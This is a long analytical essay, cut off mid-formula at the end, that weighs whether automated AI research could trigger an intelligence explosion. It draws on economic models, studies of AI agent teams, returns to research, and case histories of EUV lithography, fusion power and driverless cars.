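Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is research input and *δ* is a constant. A positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The discount for duplication is *λ*, between 0 and 1. If *λ* is 0.5, a hundred times as much research makes progress ten times as fast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also uses a simple economic model, and predicts that developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

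In July, Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, objected that such models let technology advance at any speed, given enough researchers (Trammell, 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). He imagines a robot factory whose engineers are trying to make robots faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join them, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably several times over. If doubling productivity normally takes two years and *λ* is 0.5, the standard equation implies that about 11 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes.

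According to Trammell, the useful research input is the smaller of two quantities: the raw input, such as the number of researchers, and "parallelization technology", meaning whatever allows them to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory's production line would count as parallelization technology, because engineers could use it to test many changes at the same time. If a laboratory's tools let only 2,000 researchers work usefully at once, employing 100,000 does not make its work any faster than employing 2,000.

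The limit isn't a constant of nature, because better tools can raise it. Trammell gives the rule in words, and one way to put it into the equation is to replace *R* with min(*R*, *P*), where *P* is the greatest research input that current tools can use. The outcome then depends on how fast *P* grows:

- If *P* grows at least as fast as research input, the explosion happens as in the standard model.
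- If *P* grows faster than technology itself but more slowly than research input, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If *P* grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that *λ* and *β* are both 1 and that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of *A* quadruples the research input, so *R* grows as *A*². At the start, *R* and *P* are equal, and *A* is growing at a rate that would double it in 12 months if the rate stayed constant.

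| Growth of *P* | First doubling of *A* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time until *A* is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As *A*² or faster | 8.7 months | 4.3 months | 2.2 months | 17 months |
| As *A*^1.5 | 10.1 months | 7.2 months | 5.1 months | 34 months |
| As *A* | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |

In the first two rows *A* becomes infinite at a finite date, which is the mathematical singularity. In the last row it never does.

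These results depend heavily on where *P* starts. Trammell expects *P* to make a large one-time jump when AI takes over from people, because new copies of an AI system need no education and can share code and experiment logs. If *P* starts ten times higher, the thousandfold improvement takes two years instead of ten. The limit in the last row has no effect for about 16 months, and after that *A* doubles every five weeks. Growth at that rate could be far too fast for people to follow, even if it never accelerates again.

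Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence for one, and especially for its date, is incomplete. If AI algorithms have improved faster than research input has grown, forecasters usually conclude that the returns to research effort are high enough for automated research to start an explosion. Trammell replies that they also need to know how quickly *P* can grow, which hardly anyone has studied. He thinks that in the past *P* mostly kept up, and that a shortage of researchers usually limited progress. The historical record therefore gives little information about what happens when researchers are plentiful.

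Even the milder discount is hard to measure. Tadepalli notes that researchers can estimate *λ* from past growth data only in combination with the model's other parameters.

### Teams of AI agents

AI workers avoid much of what Brooks described. A new copy can start with everything the existing copies know, so nobody has to stop work to train it. Organising the copies is still difficult. In January 2026 the software company Cursor described its attempts to have many agents write one program. At first the agents had equal status and used locks to avoid editing the same files. Twenty of them did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then had some agents plan and others carry out the plans. Willison (2026) describes FastRender, a web browser that thousands of parallel agents built in this research. The browser was an experiment rather than a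 finished product, but the new organisation let far more agents work together usefully, and Cursor did not need a better theory of coordination first.

Identical copies also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the earlier example of eight designs, if all the copies favoured the same design, the company would run eight tests but learn about only one design. Trammell regards this as a severe limitation today, but expects developers eventually to build AI teams that think in more varied ways than human teams do.

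*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with small teams on six sets of tasks. On financial analysis, the best type of team did 80.8% better than a single agent, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, every type of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although only a third agent's work was necessary. Averaged over all the tasks, teams made almost no difference.

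That average is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, because Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent. They measured whether dividing a fixed amount of thinking among agents helps, whereas an explosion would greatly increase the amount. The teams also had at most four agents, and the models are now more than a year old.

Larger teams of AI agents have had mixed results. *Silo-Bench* (2026) split the information needed for a task among several agents and compared them with one agent that had all of it. With two agents, the success rate was 15–49% lower than the single agent's, and with fifty it was 80–100% lower on the harder tasks. Developers wouldn't normally divide a problem this way if one agent could hold all the information, so these losses are closer to a worst case. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed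 more tasks in total when the group doubled from 10 agents to 20, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency score fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested Brooks's idea on teams of 1 to 32 agents building web applications. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight. If the agents were only dividing a fixed job, each would keep processing less text as the team grew, so the rise beyond eight suggests that coordination took up more of their effort. This result doesn't show that eight agents finished soonest or wrote the best software.

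Research seems to suit teams better when agents can try different ideas separately and share what works. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents tried to improve the training of a small language model. They formed three teams to work on the model's architecture, the training schedule and the optimiser (the method that adjusts the weights). The teams needed 34 experiments to reach a score that took a single agent 65. They also ran experiments in parallel, so the saving in calendar time was probably larger. In a further comparison, the teams found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100.

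The advantage extends to some physical work. *ENPIRE* (2026) gave each of several agents its own robot and let them copy one another's successful training methods. Adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time to find a method that worked reliably. *Efficient Tree-Structured Deep Research with Adaptive Resource Allocation* produced research reports of similar quality up to five times faster by running parts of the research in parallel.

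None of these experiments measures how fast *P* can grow. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, and seeing where extra agents stop helping. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how far that point moves. One problem he suggests is NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has used this contest to compare people and agents by cost. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In July, METR's preliminary estimate was that agents were better value than people only for budgets below a threshold between $0 and $3,000. But METR varied the amount spent rather than the number of agents working at once.

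If a proof needs a thousand steps and each depends on the last, an AI that thinks ten times faster finishes in a tenth of the time, but ten copies working at the original speed may take as long as one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many important problems, including reasoning and predicting how a system changes over time, need long chains of computation that parallel machines can't replace.

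Training an AI model is one such chain, because each update starts from the weights that the previous update produced. A run of 500,000 updates at one second each takes nearly six days, however many other runs are happening at the same time. Developers can reduce the number of updates by processing more examples in each one, but only up to a point. In 2018 Christopher Shallue and colleagues at Google measured this for several types of neural network. At first, doubling the number of examples per update halved the number of updates needed. Further doublings saved less and less, and eventually nothing. This limit varied widely between networks and datasets, so a better design can raise it, but researchers have to find that design first.

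## How problems get harder as a technology advances

Even when researchers don't get in each other's way, each improvement is usually harder to make than the last. In 1986 the economist John Muth analysed a simple case in which engineers try random ways of making a part and keep the cheapest so far. Each method is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to $1. Starting from $1, the cost falls on average to 10 cents after 9 trials and 1 cent after 99. The first 9 trials save 90 cents, and the next 90 save only 9 cents, because a cheap method is harder to beat than an expensive one.

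If most technologies get harder to improve as they advance, an explosion of research could produce much less than an explosion of technology. The outcome depends on how fast the difficulty rises compared with the amount of research.

### Research effort in chips, crops and medicine

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.

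Between 1969 and 2009, American corn yields grew by about 1.6% a year, while research aimed directly at raising yields grew about 23-fold. (A broader count, which includes research on protecting crops, grew about fivefold.) Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by progress against cancer with the number of published clinical trials. In the mid-1980s, each trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, that had fallen to just over one. But research productivity in cancer had risen substantially in the decade before the mid-1980s.

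Falling research productivity doesn't have to slow a technology down. Chips kept improving at the same rate because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Productivity here is also measured in percentage gains, and the same percentage is a much larger absolute gain when the technology is already good. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes a chip about three million times as dense. With 18 times as many researchers, each one in 2014 was therefore adding well over 100,000 times as many transistors as a researcher in 1971.

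### The burden of knowledge

Some of the extra effort goes into learning what earlier researchers discovered. The economist Benjamin Jones (a different Jones from Bloom's co-author) called this the burden of knowledge in 2009. Newcomers can study for longer before contributing, or specialise more narrowly and rely on colleagues for the rest. American patents showed signs of both. Each decade, inventors' average age at first patent was rising by more than half a year and the average team size by about 17%.

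AI should remove most of the burden of mastering existing knowledge. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts that AI handles large stocks of knowledge very well. But he compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. He argues that this kind of difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents", so even a more capable researcher would face it.

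### Why entangled designs improve slowly

The structure of a technology can make the difficulty rise faster. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, extended Muth's model to technologies whose parts affect one another, as when a larger brake disc needs a different wheel. (The journal version appeared in 2011.) Each attempt at an improvement has four steps:

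1. Pick one part at random.
2. List every part whose cost changes when that part changes, including the part itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for each part on the list.
4. Keep the changes if the total cost of those parts falls, and otherwise return to the old design.

Suppose every part already costs a tenth of its maximum possible cost. If a part affects nothing else, a random redesign has a 1 in 10 chance of making it cheaper. If it affects two other parts, the redesign changes all three costs, and the chance that their total falls is 0.3³/3!, or about 1 in 220.

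After a large number of attempts *t*, the cost *c* of the whole technology follows

*c* ∝ *t*^(−1/(*γD*))

where *γ* measures how hard individual parts are to improve and equals 1 in Muth's example. *D* is the design complexity. To find it, take each part and look at all the redesigns that would change its cost. The one that disturbs the fewest parts is the most likely to succeed, so write down how many parts it disturbs. *D* is the highest of these numbers. The part with the highest number improves most slowly, and eventually it accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. The total number of parts doesn't affect the slope at all.

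With *γ* = 1, the formula gives:

| Design complexity *D* | Cost after twice as many attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Cost after 1,000 times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 0.1% |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many | 10% |
| 6 | 89% | 64 times as many | 32% |

The middle row is close to the pattern in many industries, where costs fall to about 80% of their previous level each time total production doubles. The last column matters most for a singularity. A thousandfold increase in attempts would greatly reduce the cost of a simple technology, but it would cut the cost of a very entangled one by only about two-thirds. If a single part is the bottleneck, the model also predicts long periods without progress and occasional large jumps, so recent progress would be a poor guide to the next decade.

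Real engineers don't choose changes at random, and McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. Designers can also change which parts affect each other, whereas the model keeps this fixed. If they reduced *D* from 6 to 3, halving the cost would take 8 times as many attempts instead of 64. The formula also counts attempts rather than months, so for software that a computer can test automatically, 64 times as many attempts might take an afternoon. McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing *D* with the cost histories of real technologies but didn't do it, and nobody keeps good records of failed attempts. Their model is a plausible explanation of why some technologies improve slowly, but it doesn't give a minimum development time.

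### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad challenges the claim that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He doesn't call such growth impossible, but he thinks it is so unusual that supporters of the claim need very strong evidence, especially that the growth would last. For example, a famous 1960 paper extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and found that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

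His main reason for expecting AI to slow down is that ideas get harder to find. Besides chips, he cites drug development, where American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. That comparison probably overstates the problem, because regulators became stricter and a new drug has to be better than a growing number of effective older ones.

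Thorstad adds that one process that is hard to speed up can delay all the others. He also argues that hardware is approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

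This last argument depends on the measurement scale. In chess, each additional 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Walsh (2016), who is also sceptical of a singularity, points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale.

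Thorstad also warns that even mildly diminishing returns, compounded over many cycles of self-improvement, would greatly slow growth. But the number of AI researchers would compound too, and he doesn't estimate which effect would be larger. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption and that growth in nature usually flattens into an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows when progress from automated AI research would flatten. If it did so only after AI had become a thousand times more capable, Vinge would still have called the result a singularity.

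### Naam's calculation and Gwern's reply

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam gives a numerical version of the argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind of intelligence *N* is proportional to *N*². An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. That successor has a smaller lead over its own designer, so it could improve on itself only by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 19%. Multiplied together, all the gains come to 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2, so the AI's successors never exceed twice its intelligence. Walsh has a similar example, in which each gain is half the one before.

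The ceiling comes from assuming that each AI makes one attempt of fixed length and then hands over to its successor. Suppose instead that the AI keeps working, and does *N* units of work a month when its intelligence is *N*. If reaching intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of work in total, each further unit of intelligence takes about 2*N* units of work, so intelligence rises by half a unit every month, forever. An *N*² problem prevents a takeoff, as Naam says, but it doesn't stop progress.

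The essayist Gwern makes a related objection in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, that Naam keeps the AI's resources fixed when it could use more computers. Problems that are impossible to solve exactly also often have good approximate solutions. AlphaFold later solved much of protein folding, which Naam had used as an example of a problem that stayed hard despite trillions of times more computing power per dollar.

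Gwern also replies more generally that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 476 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. The rating formula implies that it would score about 94% against him in single games and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern also notes that humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. Each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, but only humans have remade the planet.

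These examples are about competition, where an agent only has to be better than its rivals. They are good evidence that slightly superhuman AI could take control of events away from people, but weaker evidence of how fast technology would improve. The designers of a fusion reactor have to reach a fixed temperature and pressure, and being slightly better than another team doesn't help if both fall short.

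### Returns to research effort

Economists use the *returns to research effort*, or *r*, to measure how much a technology improves with more research as its problems get harder. Doubling the research input multiplies the technology's performance by 2^*r*. Naam's *N*² problem has an *r* of 0.5, because doubling the work multiplies intelligence by √2.

For AI software, performance usually means efficiency, or how little computing a given result needs. When AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty of the research, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer. In the simplest model, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the previous one if *r* is 2, and twice as long if *r* is 0.5.

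The economic model *GATE* (2025) relies on an earlier estimate of about 1.25 for several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess programs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models, with central values from about 1.2 to 1.9. The central value is 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09.

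Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting the papers published in each subfield, and compared it with existing estimates of how fast the software became more efficient. They acknowledge that this data has weaknesses. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. They also had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume steady progress.

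They also tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. Taking logarithms of these growth rates, and giving computing two-thirds of the weight, the result is

*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

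This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI. Including it would lower the growth of research input and raise *r*.

A bigger problem is that AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. If computing contributes two-thirds of research input and the supply of chips stays fixed, only the remaining third grows when AI researchers multiply. Ho and Whitfill show that *r* must then be divided by three, which puts all their estimates below 1, with the one for language models falling from 1.89 to 0.63. The limit is even stricter if experiments are completely indispensable.

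*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives two further reasons to doubt the estimates. First, they use the efficiency of *training* a model, while the number of automated researchers depends on the efficiency of *running* one. Second, some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more when developers have a lot of computing power. Computing power grew enormously over the same years, so the estimates may attribute to research some gains that came partly from more chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that better training data, rather than better algorithms, may explain most of the measured progress.

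Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. He estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, and finds an explosion in 49% of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving now, since existing estimates differ about tenfold. An *r* above 1 in AI software is therefore plausible, but the data are too imprecise to confirm it or rule it out.

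### Why an *r* above 1 in software says little about fusion or medicine

Returns to research differ greatly between fields. For the cases that Bloom and colleagues studied, dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of its research input gives a rough *r*. It is about 5 for chips and 0.2 for corn, or 0.4 for corn on the broader count of research. If these values held, a thousand times as much research would make software with an *r* of 1.26 about 6,000 times as efficient. The same increase would raise corn yields only about fourfold at an *r* of 0.2, even if the plant's biology allowed it.

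A high *r* causes an explosion only if the technology also does the research. Naam points out that for decades Intel used its own chips to design better ones, yet the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. Faster chips helped Intel's engineers but didn't create more engineers. Corn, drugs and fusion reactors don't create researchers either. AI could supply these fields with a vast amount of research from outside, and each field's *r* would determine how much progress resulted.

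AI also supplies only part of what research in these fields needs. Suppose, for illustration, that *r* was 1 and that thinking made up a tenth of the input to fusion research, a made-up figure, while experimental machines made up the rest. A thousand times as much thinking with the same machines would then multiply performance by 1,000^0.1, or about 2, under the formula Ho and Whitfill apply to computing. Fusion research depends heavily on its machines. Physicists improved the standard measure of fusion performance about ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. Progress in the leading type of reactor then nearly stopped for two decades, largely because the next step required a much bigger machine.

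In medicine, even a single *r* for one disease would be misleading, since HIV drugs advanced so much faster than HIV vaccines.

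## From a working prototype to reliable production

A prototype only has to work once, but a factory has to turn out working products every day, at a price customers will pay. That requires almost every step to go right almost every time. Suppose making a chip takes 1,000 steps and any failed step ruins it. If each step goes right 99.9% of the time, the *yield*, or share of good chips, is 0.999^1000, about 37%. At 99.99%, the yield is about 90%. Engineers have to run a step tens of thousands of times to find a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts, so they learn some of what they need only after production has begun.

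### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers print circuits with lithography machines, which use light to project a pattern from a plate called a mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light at 13.5 nanometres. The most advanced AI chips now depend on EUV lithography, which took 33 years to get from the first image to the first product on sale. Most of the dates below come from *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024).

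| Year | Milestone | Years before the first products |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presents the first images | 33 |
| 1990 | The American company AT&T prints 50-nanometre patterns | 29 |
| 2006 | The Dutch company ASML ships prototype machines to two research centres | 13 |
| 2008 | One of those centres makes the first test chips | 11 |
| 2010 | ASML ships a pre-production machine to Samsung | 9 |
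| 2013 | ASML ships its first production machine | 6 |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC ship the first products | 0 |

Kinoshita's audience in 1986 seemed unwilling to believe him. The same year, reviewers for the US government rejected a proposal from AT&T's Bell Labs, partly because they thought nobody would ever need features as small as 100 nanometres on a silicon chip. Four years later, AT&T's researchers printed features half that size, according to *EUV Lithography*. But their light came from a synchrotron, which is a large particle accelerator, and they had only shown that the principle worked.

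The light source turned out to be the hardest part. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten mirrors, about 3% (0.7^10) is left, so a factory needs a powerful source to print wafers quickly. ASML's machines make the light by firing a laser at 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin every second. The first machines got only around 10 watts of usable light, but factories needed about 250 watts, which ASML first demonstrated in 2017. One important improvement was to hit each drop twice, first to flatten it and then to vaporise it.

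Each mirror in an EUV machine has dozens of thin layers, and its shape has to be accurate to a fraction of a nanometre, so engineers needed better ways to measure mirrors before they could polish them well enough. Tin from the light source also dirtied the nearest mirror. An EUV mask is itself a mirror, and a bump a few nanometres high under its coating can spoil every chip printed with that mask. Until 2019, chipmakers couldn't buy an instrument that inspected finished masks with EUV light.

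These were largely gaps in knowledge. Nobody knew in 1990 how to get enough light out of tin or how to make a nearly perfect mask, and better theory and simulation would probably have led to some of the answers sooner. But other questions, such as how fast a mirror loses reflectivity in a factory, could be answered only by running the light source for months.

Some of the delay had other causes. The US Department of Energy ended its EUV programme in the mid-1990s because of budget cuts, and Intel had to pay to keep the researchers together. An Intel-led consortium then aimed to have a factory-ready machine by 2004. The consortium's former head later wrote that the US government's refusal to let it license Japanese suppliers had prevented strong competition. Meanwhile, engineers found ways to print much finer lines with DUV, which made EUV less urgent. DUV machines can make 7-nanometre chips,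 although the process is slow and expensive. ASML estimates that it takes 34 lithography steps, compared with nine for EUV.

By 2005, problems with the light source, the masks and the lifetime of the mirrors were still unsolved, and one conference speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." ASML and its Japanese rivals Canon and Nikon still promised production machines by 2009. Canon gave up in 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

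VerWey gives no total for spending, but the individual sums are large. Intel approved $200 million in 1992, and its consortium committed $250 million to government laboratories in 1997. The US defence research agency DARPA estimated that it had spent $1 billion on several kinds of advanced lithography by 2005. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to ASML, partly in exchange for shares, and ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, which made its light sources.

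The last six years are therefore the most informative for a forecaster. By 2013 ASML had a complete machine, billions of dollars and rich customers who badly wanted the machine, yet six more years passed before anyone could buy a product made with it. But six years isn't a minimum development time, because engineers were still learning how to make the source brighter and more reliable.

Suppliers also had to develop their parts. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and ASML reportedly makes only 15% of it. Knowing that the machine works doesn't let a competitor copy it quickly. The Dutch government doesn't allow ASML to sell EUV machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers, some of them formerly at ASML, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but no working chips.

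### Fusion power

Fusion power has taken much longer and is still not commercially available. Physicists fused hydrogen nuclei in a laboratory in 1934. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and how long it must hold its heat, for a reactor to produce more energy than it uses. Physicists have known roughly what they need to achieve since then.

The leading design for a fusion reactor is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the hot fuel. In 1997 the European tokamak JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. Its much larger successor, ITER, has been under construction in France since 2010, and its managers now plan to start running it on deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039.

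Laser experiments have gone further by one measure, releasing more fusion energy than the laser light delivered. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. In April 2025 it got 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. As of late 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

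Supporters of fusion often blame its slow progress on a lack of money, and they have a good argument. A 1976 American plan set out five budgets. It projected a demonstration reactor by about 1990 under the largest, and possibly never under the smallest. From the late 1980s the government spent less than even the smallest budget. However, the 1990 date was a forecast by people who wanted the money, at a time when physicists understood much less about turbulence in a tokamak than they do now.

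Later delays are harder to blame on funding. The National Ignition Facility cost about $3.5 billion and opened in 2009. Its scientists hoped that by 2012 it would produce more fusion energy than its lasers delivered, but this took another ten years, mainly because the fuel capsules collapsed less evenly than simulations had predicted. ITER's partners had already committed billions when inspectors found badly shaped joints in its vacuum vessel and cracks in its cooling pipes. Lack of money probably explains much of the delay before the 2000s, though the exact share is unknown.

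A fusion power station also needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, and a way to make tritium, the scarcer of its two fuels. Physicists have good theories of both but have not yet tested either under the conditions of a working power station. They would first have to build most of the equipment for those tests.

### Driverless cars

A driverless car can work well on most roads and still fail in situations that its developers have rarely seen. Google started its project in 2009 and in 2015 gave a blind man a ride in Austin with nobody else in the car, the first such ride on public roads. The project became the company Waymo, which began trials with members of the public in Phoenix in 2017 and opened a fully driverless service to everyone there in October 2020 (Waymo, 2020). That was five years after the Austin ride and eleven years after the project started.

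Waymo had been aiming for freeway driving since 2009 but did not launch it until November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that the company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

The difficulty is partly statistical. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the roads. Even if driverless cars killed nobody, a company would need about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they were safer than that average. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take 25 years to drive that far. Waymo's fleet drove 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate would take about 15 months. A bigger fleet covers the miles sooner, but a company can't responsibly put thousands of cars on the road until it has good evidence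 from a smaller number.

Waymo was still learning how to run a freeway service 17 years into its project. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides to improve how its cars handled construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). In June it told federal regulators that its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times, and it restarted the service later in the year (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

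On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another closed work zone, though nobody was hurt. The next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the ban will last until the company proves it has fixed the problem.

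Driverless technology works on city streets. Waymo operates more than 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas and gives about half a million rides a week. The company analyzed 271 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than for human drivers (Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). An insurers' research institute analyzed 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles and found 81% fewer (ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). Waymo's figure covers only city streets, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

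### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses driverless cars to argue that AI will change the world over decades. It divides progress into four stages and proposes that each has its own speed limit.

| Stage | What happens | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
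| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods | Computing power, and a tendency to crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Developers turn the methods into useful products | The need to learn from real use, especially where mistakes are costly |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | Learning to use it well and changing old habits |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Reorganising firms and changing laws and norms |

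Only invention and innovation determine whether a technology exists, but some of the essay's best-known evidence is about diffusion. Electric power, for example, had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. That delay doesn't show that electric motors were hard to develop.

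Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feedback loop between the stages. Developers improve a product by watching people use it, so slow adoption can slow innovation too. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess after only hours of practice against itself, because it could play millions of games at no risk. Driverless cars also improved through practice, but they took more than two decades because safety limited how much each new version could drive. If most valuable technologies resemble cars more than chess, even superb AI researchers would have to wait for people to use a product before they could learn how to improve it.

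The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disputes this. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* it argues that the boldest users set the pace, and that many doctors and lawyers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide to *AI as Normal Technology* that having access to a tool differs from changing how one works. In one survey, only about 12% of doctors used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis. This dispute is mostly about diffusion. The cautious majority matters less for development, because a developer can learn plenty from a few bold customers.

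The AI Futures Project has a better objection, which is that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so decades of road testing can't be inherently necessary. A future AI that learned as efficiently could become a good driver quickly. That is probably right, but proving that a car is safe is a separate task from learning to drive safely. Teenagers get a licence after a short test, and they crash more than older drivers. If regulators want evidence about deaths that happen once in 80 million miles, somebody has to drive the miles or produce a simulation that the regulators trust.

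Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* also raises the possibility that an AI that became extremely good at programming would acquire general skills and then need little feedback in other fields. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would remove limits that lie outside the AI, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. AI now does much more of the work of developing its successors than it did when they wrote.

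### More code than finished software

Software is a useful test because it needs no factories. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The tools ranged from ones that complete a line of code to agents that work on a task alone.

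| Output after adopting all the types of tool | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still do. In their classification, the most independent agents help write code, save changes and submit them for review, but no tool directly helps manage whole projects or prepare releases. People also have to check the code agents submit.

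They estimate how well extra AI output can replace human effort at the next step. Their estimate of this *elasticity of substitution* is 0.25, where zero would mean that it can't replace human effort at all. In their model, unlimited output from one step can raise output at the next by at most

(1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

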